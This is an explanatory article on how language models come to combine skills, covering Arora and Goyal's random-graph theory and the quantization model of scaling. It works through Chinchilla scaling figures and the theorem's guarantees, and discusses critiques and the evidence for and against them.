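# Random-graph and quantization theories of how language models acquire combinations of skills

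## What are these theories trying to explain?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training improves its predictions by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. During training, the model also gains abilities that nobody trained it for separately, such as adding numbers or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Larger models have more of these abilities and can often use several on one task.

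Two theories try to explain how language models acquire combinations of skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) describes text as a random network that links passages to the skills a reader needs for them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model's knowledge as a stock of discrete units, called quanta, that grows as the model does. Both start from a puzzling fact about scale, which is that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, and a short formula predicts the fall quite well, but no such formula predicts which abilities will appear, or when.

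### Prediction loss and its two parts

Language models are trained to predict the next word. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) The loss on one word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 1/2, and 4.6 if it was 1/100. The average loss over a long text is called the cross-entropy loss, and training reduces this average.

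The loss cannot go down to zero, because people do not write predictably. Suppose that after "she poured herself a cup of", half of all writers put "tea" and the other half "coffee". The best possible model gives each word probability 1/2 and has a loss of 0.69 every time. This unavoidable loss is the entropy of language. Now take a worse model, which gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1. Its average loss is half of 0.105 plus half of 2.303, or about 1.20. The extra 0.51, which comes from the model's errors, is the excess entropy.

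In general, write p(w) for the true probability of the next word w and q(w) for the model's probability. Then

Σ p(w) ln(1/q(w)) = Σ p(w) ln(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)),

or cross-entropy = entropy + excess entropy. The last term, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Anyone with the model and some text can measure the left-hand side, but separating the terms on the right requires p, and a corpus shows only which word one writer chose. Arora and Goyal point out that estimating the excess directly would require human readers. Researchers instead train many models, watch how the loss falls, and infer the level at which it would stop.

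### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Their formula for the loss L is the best-known scaling law, and it goes by the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they then built on the strength of their results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

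Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant estimates the entropy of text. The N term is there because even a perfectly trained model of limited size falls short of the ideal predictor, and the D term because training stops after a limited amount of text. Together these two terms are the excess entropy. (Arora and Goyal print the constant as 1.61, which makes no difference to their argument, since they use only the general shape of the law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got somewhat different exponents.)

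Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting its numbers into the formula and then scaling up gives the figures below. These figures are illustrations, because the model sizes are above the range of the original fit.

| Parameters | Training tokens | N term | D term | Excess entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 1.859 |
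| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

Ten times more data roughly halves the D term, because 10^0.28 is about 1.9. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the computation, halves the excess entropy but reduces the total loss by only 6%.

Even this small a change in loss can matter to what a model can do, because most of the loss is entropy that no model can remove. The model's mistakes account for the rest, which has fallen by half.

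The N and D terms are power laws. In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, so multiplying the second by ten always changes the first by the same factor. In the example, the D term falls from 0.163 to 0.086 with the first tenfold increase in data, then to 0.045 and 0.024 with the next two. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the D term is a straight line, and no point on that line marks where a model should suddenly gain a new ability.

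### Emergence

Some abilities do seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 score close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the score jumps at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA models, the jump comes at 68 billion. Another example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, including history and law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion do much better.

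Extrapolating from small models gives the wrong forecast for emergent abilities. The largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters, with no major change of architecture. The size at which an ability emerges can also differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance although GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

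Researchers disagree about how sudden these jumps are. Some attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, while *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps on continuous scores as well. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose accuracy was still near chance. They could not explain why accuracy rose sharply where it did.

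Some newer evidence comes from following single models through training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten training runs at each size, each from a different random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. In the run that they plot, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing of this jump varied from run to run. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

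The puzzle has two separable parts. The first is why abilities appear at all when training reduces only average prediction loss. The second is why they sometimes appear abruptly while that average changes smoothly. Arora and Goyal's theory mostly addresses the first. They hold that performance improves gradually on most tasks, and they think "slow emergence" would be the better name. Michaud and colleagues address the abruptness directly.

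### Why combinations are a separate problem

Understanding an ordinary sentence usually takes several skills at once. For example, a reader may have to resolve a pronoun, follow a "because" and know something about city councils. A composite skill is the ability to use several given skills together on one task, and m is the number of skills combined.

When m is small, a model could learn combinations of m skills the way it learns single skills, by seeing examples of each. For larger m, there are too many combinations. Even 10,000 skills, fewer than the tens of thousands that Arora and Goyal have in mind, form about 4 × 10^14 different sets of four.

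Chinchilla's training text contains 14 billion passages of 100 tokens each. If each passage calls for ten skills, a generous assumption, it contains 210 sets of four skills. The whole corpus could then show at most about 3 × 10^12 sets of four, even if none occurred twice, which is less than 1% of the possible sets. For sets of five (m = 5), the share drops to about four in a million. The corpus is easily large enough to contain every pair and every triple.

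Arora and Goyal conclude that a model competent at even 10% of such combinations must handle many that were absent from its training text. They contrast this with the view, often summed up as "stochastic parrots", that everything a model does was already somewhere in the corpus. They also compare it with the linguist Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument that children hear too little language to learn it from examples alone. If models do have this competence, memorised examples cannot explain it, though the counting does not prove that they have it.

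The calculation also overstates how much the corpus covers, because it treats all skills as equally common. Words, for example, are not equally common. Zipf's law is a power law relating how often a word occurs to its rank among the most frequent words. *Zipf's law revisited* (Linders and Louwerse, 2022) traces it to the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup. In the simplest version, frequency is proportional to 1/rank. If the most common word in a collection of texts occurs 60,000 times, the second occurs 30,000 times, the third 20,000, the hundredth 600 and the ten-thousandth 6.

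Under Zipf's law, a few items account for much of the total, but the many rare items also add up to a substantial share. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words that followed the law exactly, the ten most common words would make up 30% of all text, and the 9,000 rarest would together make up 24%. Real texts follow the law only roughly. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 books and other texts, and the most successful version fitted a little over 40% of them.

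If skills are distributed in roughly this way, combinations of rare skills are far scarcer than the average combination. If four skills each appear independently in one passage out of a thousand, all four appear together in one passage out of 10^12, so 14 billion passages will most likely contain no example.

### The two theories in brief

In Arora and Goyal's random-graph theory, the unit of text is a text-piece, a passage of a paragraph to a few pages that requires K randomly drawn skills. The links between text-pieces and their skills form a network called the skill graph. Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and do not try to explain how training works or why loss falls. They assume that the excess entropy shows up as mistakes on some fraction of text-pieces, and ask how badly those mistakes could affect any large group of skills. Because the links are random, the effect is bounded,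 and a similar argument covers composite skills.

Michaud and colleagues instead derive the scaling law. A quantum, in their sense, is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers. (The name alludes to Planck's quanta of energy, not to the low-precision arithmetic that engineers call quantization.) They conjecture that models learn quanta roughly in order of use frequency (the share of predictions on which a quantum helps), and that use frequencies follow a power law similar to Zipf's. Under these assumptions, learning each quantum lowers the loss in a small, abrupt step, and the sum of many such steps looks like a smooth curve.

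The theories also measure competence differently. Arora and Goyal define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on questions about text-pieces that require the skill, so a model can be 0.7 competent at resolving pronouns. In the quantization model, a quantum is either learned or not, so a 70% success rate on pronouns would have to mean that resolving them draws on several quanta and that the model has not learned some of them.

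## How does the random-graph theory link falling loss to skills?

Arora and Goyal get from falling loss to skills in two steps: an assumption about wrong answers, then a theorem about random graphs.

### Skills, text-pieces and questions

In the theory, an unknown process produces all text. It draws K skills at random from a large pool, writes a text-piece that a reader can understand only by using those skills, and adds multiple-choice questions to test that understanding. Arora and Goyal call these cloze questions, after a fill-in-the-blank test. The questions appear only at test time. The model has to choose the right answer but does not have to predict the question's wording.

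The theory's main example is a sentence that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The cloze question is "Who feared violence?", and the options are the councilmen and the demonstrators. Grammar allows either answer. To choose the councilmen, a reader must resolve the pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils, permits and demonstrations.

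The skill graph links each text-piece to the skills it requires. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 skills and a million text-pieces, and that each text-piece requires K = 8 skills. The graph then has 8 million links, and an average skill is linked to 800 text-pieces. The theory needs there to be far fewer skills than text-pieces, but it doesn't need a list of the skills.

In the graph, competence at a skill is the share of its links that lead to text-pieces whose cloze questions the model answers correctly.

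This definition counts a failure against every skill that the text-piece requires. If the model fails on the Winograd sentence only because it lacks information about permits, the failure still lowers its measured competence at pronouns and at "because". Arora and Goyal chose this rule because the alternative would require a theory of what skills are and how they combine, which nobody has. They describe the result as a lower bound on the model's true competence.

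The lower bound can be far below the model's true competence. If a model applies every skill correctly 95% of the time, independently, and understands a text-piece only when all eight of its skills work, it succeeds on 0.95^8, or 66%, of text-pieces. Its measured competence at each skill is then roughly 0.66 instead of 0.95. The rule can therefore support claims that a model has at least a certain level of competence, but it is a poor way to find out which skill a model lacks.

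### From prediction loss to wrong answers

A human reader is certain that the councilmen feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. According to Arora and Goyal, language models of around 2016 were split roughly 50/50 on such questions. A model that gives the right answer probability 1/2 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, all of which is excess entropy.

Ambiguous pronouns are common in ordinary text, and a model that cannot tell who "they" are will often mispredict the words that follow, even though the text seldom includes a question about who feared violence. *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* (Chen and Arora, 2024), a university lecture, gives an example without any question in it. A glass falls off a table onto a marble floor, and the word to predict is either "shattered" or "bounced". If human writers choose "shattered" 7 times out of 8 and a confused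 model gives it probability 1/8, the excess entropy at that word is (7/8) ln 7 − (1/8) ln 7, or 1.46.

A model with low average excess entropy cannot make errors of this size often, because excess entropy is never negative and the errors therefore cannot cancel out. With Chinchilla's estimated average of 0.247 per token, at most 17% of tokens could have an excess of 1.46 or more. For the model with ten times the parameters and data, the limit is about 8%. Chen and Arora note that Winograd's questions, which people had considered hard for years, became trivial for language models after about a tenfold increase in scale.

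The theory needs a more exact connection, so Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on cloze questions closely tracks its excess entropy on ordinary text, "within a small multiplicative factor like 1.1". They call this the cloze sufficiency assumption. They also let the unknown process tailor the questions to the model, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy and harder to test.

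They support it with a small theorem. They divide the possible next words at any place in a text into two lists. The first has the words that human writers use there more often than the model predicts, and the second has the rest. The cloze question is which list the next word belongs to. In the earlier tea-or-coffee example, the first list contains only "coffee". Writers choose it half the time and the worse model gives it probability 0.1, so the gap is 0.4. If the excess entropy at a place is ε, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that this gap is at most √(2ε).

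The theorem gives the assumption only weak support. It sets an upper bound on the errors but does not show that they track the excess entropy. The bound also falls slowly because it scales with the square root of ε. When ε halves from 0.08 to 0.04, the bound drops only from 0.40 to 0.28. Arora and Goyal call these questions fairly artificial.

Some skills are also poorly suited to multiple-choice questions. In Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, Arora gives detecting irony as an example of a skill, but the 2023 paper concedes that such questions test irony poorly because one of the options already explains the joke. By contrast, *Skill Neologisms* (2026) points out that the assumption is trivial when the text is itself a question with one answer, such as continuing the series 1, 2, 3, 5, 8.

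### Do wrong answers track excess entropy?

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the cloze questions come from an unknown process, but researchers have compared ordinary prediction loss with performance on existing multiple-choice tests.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six collections of text and code. For each test they measured the model's loss on the words of the correct answer, given the question. They found that

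answer loss − E₂ ≈ c × (training loss − E₁)^κ,

where E₁ and E₂ are the levels at which the two losses would stop falling, and c and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the two excesses are proportional, as Arora and Goyal's assumption requires. When the second loss came from another general collection of text, κ was often near 1. For multiple-choice tests it was often below 1. If κ were 0.5, for example, halving the excess training loss would reduce the excess answer loss by only 29%.

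The relation also depends on the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Changing the training text shifted the curve a lot, while changing the architecture, model size or optimiser settings hardly shifted it. Two of their models had the same architecture and size (421 million parameters) and almost the same average loss on general text (3.63 and 3.61). The first, trained on educational web pages, had an average loss of 3.88 on test answers, and the second, trained on a broader web collection, had 4.75.

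This does little to weaken Arora and Goyal's theory, because its cloze questions concern text from the same distribution as the training text. It is more of a problem that another result showed a model called Mamba never rising above chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, although its loss on the correct answers fell along the predicted curve. A model can get better at predicting the wording of the right answer without getting better at choosing it over the wrong ones, and the theory depends on the choice improving.

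Results are mixed on whether lower loss means higher accuracy. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve when plotted against ordinary loss, regardless of model size or the method used to stretch the training data. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) has a counterexample, in which two models were trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the tests.

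*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. That figure describes individual tasks, but the cloze assumption concerns an average over all text, which can follow a regular trend even if its components do not. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) still treats models with equal loss as equally capable if they have the same training data.

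This evidence suggests that lower loss usually means fewer wrong answers when the data stays fixed, but it doesn't support a factor as tight as 1.1.

### Why averages are not enough

Arora and Goyal count a text-piece as a failure if the model's total loss on its cloze questions is at least 1/2. With a single question, a loss of 1/2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 for the right answer, so a 50/50 guess is a failure. If the average loss over all text-pieces is 0.05, at most 10% of them can be failures, because a larger share would push the average above 0.05 on its own. The failures form the error set, and θ is its share of all text-pieces.

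If θ = 0.1, skills have on average about 10% of their text-pieces in the error set. This is true of any error set, since every text-piece has the same number of links. But individual skills can be far from the average. If each text-piece needed only one skill, the model could fail on every text-piece for a tenth of the skills and on none for the rest.

The model's failures may be concentrated around particular skills, even though the links in the skill graph are random. Random links would spread the failures evenly if the failures were independent of the links, but the model has picked up some information about the graph because its training text comes from the same distribution as the test text. Arora and Goyal have no theory of where the failures fall, so they have to allow for any error set of the given size.

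Even then, simple counting sets a limit. If a fifth of the skills each had more than half of their text-pieces in the error set, the error set would need more than 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all links in the graph, but it has only 10%. So at least 80% of skills have at most 50% of their text-pieces in the error set. The theorem improves on this limit by using the randomness of the links.

### Covering every error set at once

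The theorem has two more quantities besides θ and K. The share of skills exempt from the guarantee is a, and b is the factor by which the other skills may exceed the average failure rate. It requires b > 1 and ab < 1. The condition is

Kθ · KL(ab‖a) > H(θ).

Here H(θ) = θ ln(1/θ) + (1−θ) ln(1/(1−θ)) is the binary entropy, which measures how many different error sets of size θ there are. KL is relative entropy, the same quantity as excess entropy, for an event with only two outcomes:

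KL(x‖a) = x ln(x/a) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−a)).

It measures how unlikely it is that an event with probability a will occur in a share x of many independent trials. Arora and Goyal write the condition as

H(θ) + Kθ [H(ab) − ab ln(1/a) − (1−ab) ln(1/(1−a))] < 0,

which is the same thing, because the expression in square brackets equals −KL(ab‖a).

When the condition holds and the graph is very large, it is almost certain that, for every error set of share θ, at least a share 1−a of the skills have at most a share bθ of their text-pieces in that set. This result therefore applies to whichever error set training produces.

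The proof uses the probabilistic method, a standard technique in combinatorics. To show that a random object has no defects, one calculates the expected number of defects. If that number is far below 1, the object almost certainly has none. Here a defect is an error set together with a group of unlucky skills.

If the guarantee fails for some error set, then some group containing a share a of the skills has more than a share bθ of each skill's text-pieces in the error set. Adding up these skills' links shows that the group receives more than a share ab of all links from the error set. But each link leads to the group with probability only a. With a = 0.2 and b = 3.1, a fifth of the skills would have to receive more than 62% of the error set's links.

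For one error set and one group chosen in advance, the probability of a defect is at most e^(−KθM·KL(ab‖a)), where M is the number of text-pieces and KθM is the number of links leaving the error set. There are at most e^(M·H(θ)) error sets, so the expected number of defects is at most the product of these two bounds. This product shrinks to zero as M grows if Kθ·KL(ab‖a) is larger than H(θ). The choice of group adds another factor, which is negligible if there are far fewer skills than text-pieces.

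In the graph with a million text-pieces and 10,000 skills, if K = 8 and θ = 0.1, then 800,000 links leave the error set. By chance, about 160,000 of these would go to a given group of 2,000 skills, but a defect requires 496,000. The probability of reaching that number is about e^(−334,900). There are about e^(325,100) possible error sets and e^(5,000) possible groups, so the expected number of defects is about e^(−4,800), and there are almost certainly none.

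### What the theorem guarantees

With θ = 0.1, H(θ) is 0.325. For K = 8, the condition becomes KL(ab‖a) > 0.325/0.8, or 0.406. With a = 0.2, the smallest b that satisfies it is about 3.1. So if the model fails on 10% of text-pieces, at least 80% of skills have at most about 31% of their text-pieces in the error set, which means the model's competence at these skills is at least 0.69.

The guarantee is stronger when it covers fewer skills. In the same example, at least 90% of skills have at most 45% of their text-pieces in the error set, and at least half have at most 18%. Arora and Goyal plot all such pairs as a "performance curve".

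The next table keeps a at 0.2. It shows the largest share of failures that the theorem allows for the best 80% of skills.

| Skills per text-piece (K) | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 40% | 21% |
| 8 | 56% | 31% | 16% |
| 16 | 45% | 24% | 13% |

In the table, competence improves steadily as the error set shrinks. Arora and Goyal reach their result about combinations by applying the same method to small sets of skills instead of single skills.

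The guarantee gets stronger as text-pieces need more skills, because a larger K adds links from each possible error set without increasing the number of such sets. More links make a lopsided outcome less likely, just as 1,600 coin flips are less likely than 800 to come up at least 60% heads. When K is 2, θ is 0.1 and a is 0.2, no value of b satisfies the condition, so the theorem adds nothing to simple counting.

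With K = 8, an average text-piece requires 1.6 skills from any given fifth of the skills, and only 6% of text-pieces require four or more. If the model fails on 10% of text-pieces, the worst case for that fifth is that these are the text-pieces requiring the most of its skills. Even these require only 3.7 on average, so the model would fail on about 23% of the text-pieces for each skill in that fifth. With K = 16, the figure is about 19%. Failures cannot concentrate on a few skills because hardly any text requires mainly those skills.

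These worst cases are milder than the theorem's 31% and 24%, so the theorem could be stronger. Arora and Goyal say that arguments of this kind "allow a fair bit of slop".

They conclude from the effect of K that complex text, such as a college textbook, should teach a model skills better than a primary-school reader does, because it presumably needs more skills per passage. They say this fits experts' intuition, but they know of no study that separates scaling laws by text quality.

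The conclusion depends on θ being the same for both kinds of text, and there is reason to doubt that. The imaginary model that applies each skill correctly 95% of the time fails on 34% of text-pieces when K is 8 and on 56% when K is 16. To fail on only 34% when K is 16, it would have to be better at every skill.

θ is also hard to estimate for a real model. Suppose the average cloze loss per text-piece equaled Chinchilla's excess entropy per token, 0.247. The error set could then contain up to 49% of all text-pieces. With K = 8 and a = 0.2, the theorem's upper bound on the failure rate would exceed 100%, so it would guarantee nothing. Reducing the average loss to 0.05, and θ to 0.1, would take more than a hundredfold increase in both parameters and data. The theorem is therefore more informative about how competence improves with scale than about how competent any particular model is.

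### Are the skills in a text random?

The proof treats each link as an independent draw. Chen and Arora call this the mixing assumption, and in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) calls the random combination of skills the framework's important point. The argument for it builds on the Winograd sentence. Passages that require resolving a pronoun would describe all sorts of situations, so the other skills they need would also vary. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that its assumptions were "not crazy by any means".

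Skills in real text are not independent. A passage that requires knowledge of city councils is more likely than most to require knowledge of permits too. Wei, Du and colleagues argue in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) that complex skills build on basic ones, that certain skills often occur together, and that a few combinations are common while most are rare. They used a map of which skills occur together to write 4,000 training examples, and compared these with 4,000 examples based on random pairs of skills. On WildBench, a test of complex requests, a version of Llama-3-8B scored 36.3 after training on the map-based examples and 30.8 after training on the random pairs. They suggest that random combinations can produce incoherent instructions. This evidence is indirect because it concerns which training data is useful, not how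 skills mix in ordinary text.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on how many independent choices of skills a text-piece contains, which nobody has measured. If skills always came in fixed pairs, a text-piece with 16 skills would contain only eight independent draws. The guarantee for K = 16 would then weaken to the one for K = 8, with a limit of 31% instead of 24%. If all of a text-piece's skills came as one fixed bundle, the model could fail completely on some bundles and succeed on all the others, exactly as when K = 1.

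In the fuller version of their theory, Arora and Goyal divide the corpus into clusters, such as newspapers, science and computer code, and assume the draws are random within each cluster. The theorem then applies to each cluster separately. But the scaling law describes only the total loss, so the theory cannot predict how fast the model improves within a cluster.

The theory also does not include prerequisites among skills. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine models through training on 91 simple and composite tasks. The tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and composite tasks mostly emerged after their components. The theorem is compatible with this order because it does not specify which skills fall into the exempt share, but it cannot explain the order. Other graph models add some of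 the missing structure. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) arranges skills in levels, and *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) includes a learning process.

Skills that occur with unequal frequency are easier to accommodate. Arora and Goyal replace each skill with identical copies, in proportion to how often text requires it. The theorem still holds, but its shares of skills are weighted by frequency. They infer from this that models tend to reach a given level of competence sooner on more frequent skills.

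Because of the weighting, the exemption can cover many more skills than the value of a suggests. If 10,000 skills followed Zipf's law exactly, the rarest 8,600 or so would account for only 20% of all links. With a = 0.2, the model could do badly at all of them without violating the theorem, which would guarantee competence only at the 1,400 or so most common skills.

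## Why should skill combinations improve almost as fast as single skills?

The basic theorem covers one skill at a time. To extend it to combinations, Arora and Goyal treat every set of m skills as one composite skill, which they call an m-tuple, and apply the theorem again. They conclude that when the loss falls by a factor of m, the guarantee that held for single skills before the drop now holds for m-tuples.

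### Treating a combination as one skill

The obvious way to apply the theorem to combinations is to regroup the skills inside each text-piece. A text-piece that requires eight random skills also requires four random pairs, so it has four links in a graph of pairs. The theorem is weaker when there are fewer links. If the model fails on 10% of text-pieces, the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 31% for the best 80% of single skills, but at most 40% for the best 80% of pairs. For sets of four, each text-piece has only two links, and the theorem gives no better limit than simple counting. Arora and Goyal call this estimate weak and often trivial.

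Their better estimate keeps the number of links per piece constant by using longer pieces of text. They divide the test text at random into groups of m text-pieces and join each group into one long piece. With K = 8 and m = 2, a joined piece requires 16 random skills, or eight random pairs. In general, a joined piece requires mK skills, or K random m-tuples, so each piece in the new graph has K links, as in the old one.

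Joining text-pieces also raises the failure rate, because a joined piece keeps all the cloze questions of its parts and counts as a failure if the model answers any of them wrong. If the average loss on a single text-piece is δ, the average loss on a joined piece is mδ, and up to a share 2mδ of the joined pieces can be failures. If a better model lowers the average loss on single pieces to δ/m, its average loss on joined pieces is δ, so θ is 2δ again. Since K and θ are both unchanged, the same values of a and b satisfy the theorem's condition.

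The next table works this out for K = 8 and a = 0.2. It starts from a model that fails on 10% of text-pieces and assumes that this failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in both parameters and training data. Each entry is the highest failure rate that the theorem allows for the best 80% of skills or combinations.

| Tenfold increases | θ | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of 4 | Sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
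| 0 | 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% | no guarantee |
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

The 31% moves one column to the right with each increase, from single skills to pairs, then to sets of four, then to sets of eight. Chen and Arora present this as a general law, in which the curve for m-tuples becomes the curve for 2m-tuples after every tenfold increase.

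All the values in the table change gradually. The limit for sets of eight goes from no guarantee to 98%, then 56%, then 31%, which fits Arora and Goyal's preference for the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* makes the same point as a criticism, arguing that the theory contains no phase transition if emergence means that the largest m with an acceptable failure rate keeps growing.

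The entries are also worst cases. Arora and Goyal call their results "provable lower bounds" on the gains and think the theory may underestimate the real rate because it leaves out how the models work internally.

### Sets of eight and the training text

Three tenfold increases in both parameters and data should cut the excess entropy by a factor of eight. The published Chinchilla formula gives 7.8, so the approximation is good. These increases require about a million times as much computation.

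Summaries of the result often get this condition wrong. *Skill Neologisms* attributes the doubling to a tenfold increase in parameters alone, and Quanta Magazine attributes it to a tenfold increase in either parameters or data. Neither change alone would come close to halving Chinchilla's excess entropy of 0.247. Ten times the parameters would reduce it only to 0.201, and ten times the data only to 0.169.

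Arora and Goyal illustrate the result with 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10^10 tokens, about as many as models like GPT-2 were trained on. If people consider this model good at individual skills, a larger model trained on 10^13 tokens should be proficient in most combinations of eight skills.

A language model cannot have seen most combinations of eight skills during training. Ten thousand skills form about 2.5 × 10^27 different sets of eight. A training corpus of 10^13 tokens contains 10^11 passages of 100 tokens. If each passage requires 16 skills, it contains 12,870 sets of eight, so the whole corpus could contain at most 1.3 × 10^15 of the possible sets, or about one in two trillion.

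The paper's general formula does not match this example. It gives the training data needed for m-tuples as c^m · D tokens, where D is the original amount and c is about 10. For m = 8 that would be 10^18 tokens. But the corollary requires a tenfold increase only for each doubling of m, which gives c^(log₂ m) · D, or 10^13 tokens. The error does not affect the argument, because Arora and Goyal use the larger number to check that the corpus is too small, and even 10^18 is far less than the 10^32 ordered 8-tuples they compare it with.

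A more serious gap is the assumption that the small model is good at individual skills. The theorem guarantees nothing about single skills when the cloze loss is 0.247, Chinchilla's excess entropy, and the formula gives a higher excess entropy, about 1.0, for a model with a billion parameters and 10^10 training tokens. The corollary would therefore guarantee nothing about sets of eight skills either.

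Arora and Goyal connect the example with Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which concludes that evolution must have given children a universal grammar. A language model has no built-in grammar, because its parameters start as random numbers. Arora and Goyal attribute its success with unseen combinations to the scaling law.

### Slingshot generalization

They call it slingshot generalization when a model becomes better at a skill than the amount of training text for that skill would seem to allow. They introduce the idea with a thought experiment in which each piece of text uses exactly one of S equally common skills, so a corpus of D tokens contains D/S tokens per skill.

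If the data term of the scaling law dominates, a model trained on the whole corpus of D tokens has an average excess entropy proportional to 1/D^0.28. For at least half of the skills, the excess is at most twice this average. A model of the same size trained only on the D/S tokens of text for one of the S skills would have an excess proportional to (S/D)^0.28, which is larger by a factor of S^0.28. With 10,000 skills, that factor is about 13.

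The scaling law can predict a lower error than the naive form of classical learning theory, which puts the error after n examples at 1/√n or more. With 10^10 tokens and 100,000 skills, each skill gets 100,000 tokens, so the classical error is 0.0032, while the scaling law gives 0.0016 (ignoring constants in both). The two don't conflict, because the classical figure assumes a learner with no inductive bias (a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others). Arora and Goyal suggest that the model's architecture provides such a bias, and that its parameters capture structure common to all the skills. They compare this to learning a sixth language, which is easier than learning a second.

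That explanation is plausible, but the thought experiment doesn't test it. The factor of 13 depends on assuming that a corpus for one skill would obey the same formula, with the same constants, as a mixed corpus. A corpus of only two-digit additions might be much easier to learn than the formula implies, in which case the advantage of mixed training would shrink or disappear. Arora and Goyal call the experiment simplistic.

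*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* regards competence at combinations as a key example of slingshot generalization. It derives the improvement in both single skills and combinations from the scaling law. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* criticises the theory for assuming that law and offers a model that tries to derive the best balance of parameters and data.

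### Do the combined skills have to interact?

The skills in the Winograd sentence depend on each other, since resolving the pronoun requires the knowledge about councils. Arora and Goyal's definition of a composite skill fits this case because it measures competence at an m-tuple of skills on text-pieces that require all m of them. Such text-pieces exist only if m is no larger than K.

The proof is looser than the definition. A joined piece consists of unrelated passages. Its 16 skills can form eight pairs within the passages, or eight pairs with one skill from each passage, and Arora and Goyal do not specify which. The theorem holds either way because each skill is drawn independently at random.

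If each skill comes from a different passage, a pair might consist of resolving a pronoun in a news report and dividing two numbers in a recipe. To succeed at the pair, the model has to get both passages right but never has to use the two skills together, so the pair tests only reliability. A model that fails on 10% of passages gets two unrelated passages right about 81% of the time. If its failure rate falls to 5%, it gets both right about 90% of the time, which was its original success rate on one passage. On this reading, the corollary follows from ordinary arithmetic, because a model that makes m times fewer errors can get m times as many skills right at about the same rate.

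The proof applies even when no single passage can combine m skills. Suppose each passage requires only four skills and m is 8. Eight joined passages require 32 skills, or four random 8-tuples, and the theorem applies as usual. But any eight different skills must be spread over at least two passages, because no passage requires more than four. Although the definition excludes such cases, the proof doesn't depend on that restriction.

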